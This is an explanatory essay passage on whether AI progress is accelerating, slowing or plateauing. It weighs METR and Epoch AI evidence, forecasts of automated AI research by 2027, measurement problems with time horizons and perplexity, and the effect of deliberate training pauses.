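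There are good reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speedup. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster. That may be a sound reason to withhold the evidence, but it means outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

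In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could also see a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They make a lasting acceleration more likely, but Anthropic has only three models better than those it has released, and a second jump could look much like a lasting acceleration.

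### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect rapid acceleration. They forecast that in 2027 a company will be able to build AI researchers so good that it would rather use them without humans than use the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

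Their main reason is METR's review. If progress speeds up by 90% and AI causes 80% of that increase, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. Several of their simple extrapolations, which assume no further acceleration, also point to late 2027 or mid-2028. But these methods share much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The forecast also changed this much after a single report, so another report could change it back.

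Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) argued that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could probably last until 2030. It listed the most credible reasons for a change as investors losing confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or power, and AI that automates much of its own research. This is mainly a forecast about inputs. If they keep growing exponentially, Sahal's relation and a constant rate predict the same steady progress.

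In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that AI's abilities at real work are growing more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. He compares extrapolated benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the trends imply. He also finds that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal use grew far more slowly than the trends implied between June and October 2026.

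Horizons could be shorter in real work and still grow at the same rate, since METR also found that horizons differ widely between fields that improve at similar speeds. Naam's finding about growth is more important because it suggests that the rate itself is lower. But it covers only four months at one company, and staff may have given AI harder tasks as the systems improved. Both sets of figures could also be right, Naam's for real work and METR's for checkable tasks.

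METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Continued fast improvement through 2027 therefore seems more likely than a plateau. The case for a slowdown is stronger after 2027, when the leading companies may no longer be able to increase their computing power as quickly.

### Observations that would tell the patterns apart

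As long as training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a constant rate of improvement and a rate that depends on effort predict the same progress for AI. Their predictions differ only if that growth speeds up or slows down.

| Observation | Constant rate | S-curve near its ceiling | Rate depends on effort | AI speeds up research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k while compute grows as before | Stays the same | Falls | Stays the same | Rises |
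| k after growth in compute slows | Stays the same | Falls | Falls | May hold steady or rise |
| Performance against cumulative compute, on logarithmic axes | Steepens if compute slows | Bends down | Straight line | Steepens |

The most useful evidence would come from a year or two in which compute grew much more slowly and researchers kept testing models the same way. If k then fell to the level Sahal's relation predicts, slower growth in effort would be the likely cause. If k fell instead while compute was still growing fivefold a year, Foster's explanation would be more convincing, especially if the slowdown also appeared on new and harder tests.

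Time horizons are currently too imprecise for this. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that range spans 15 months of progress. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but its November report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that the problem remains.

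New tasks can also change the slope by themselves if they include another range of lengths, like two to 30 minutes, in which longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a chart of how difficult AI systems find tasks of each length whenever a test adds longer tasks. Without that chart, readers could mistake the effect of such a range for acceleration.

Epoch AI's index is better at detecting a large slowdown than a small one. It has risen by about 14 points a year, and its margin of error for a recent model is roughly three points either way. If the pace halved, the best model would be seven points below the trend after a year, which would probably stand out. A fall from 14 points a year to 12 would take several years to detect.

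Another possible measure is perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing between ten equally likely words. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same. These figures could show whether progress in pretraining is slowing while gains from reinforcement learning hide the slowdown. But no model can predict text perfectly, so perplexity has a minimum above 1 and its improvement must eventually slow. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text for the figures to be comparable.

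The constant rate can also be checked against real work. If AI's horizon in company work stops growing for years while its benchmark horizon keeps doubling, the constant rate will hold only for tasks that a computer can grade. A company deciding which jobs to give to AI would then need the figures from real work.

### Slowdowns that people choose

Axios and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused some of its training over safety concerns in August 2026 and again in September. A slowdown caused by these pauses would not be evidence that AI is maturing, because a pause reduces effort without necessarily making each unit of effort less productive.

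If the horizon doubles every four months and every leading company stops training for three months, the horizon will end the pause about 40% below its old trend. If progress then resumes at the same rate, the new line will run parallel to the old one, three months behind. If the technology were maturing, the rate would stay lower even after training resumed at full effort. A pause would not bend the line on a chart of performance against cumulative compute.

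The effect of a pause may be hard to see because other companies can keep training, and the company that pauses can keep working on its algorithms. Public charts also date models by their release, so if a company holds back a finished model, the record looks flat while the technology improves. To separate these cases, researchers need to know when companies trained their models and how much compute they used, as well as the models' scores.
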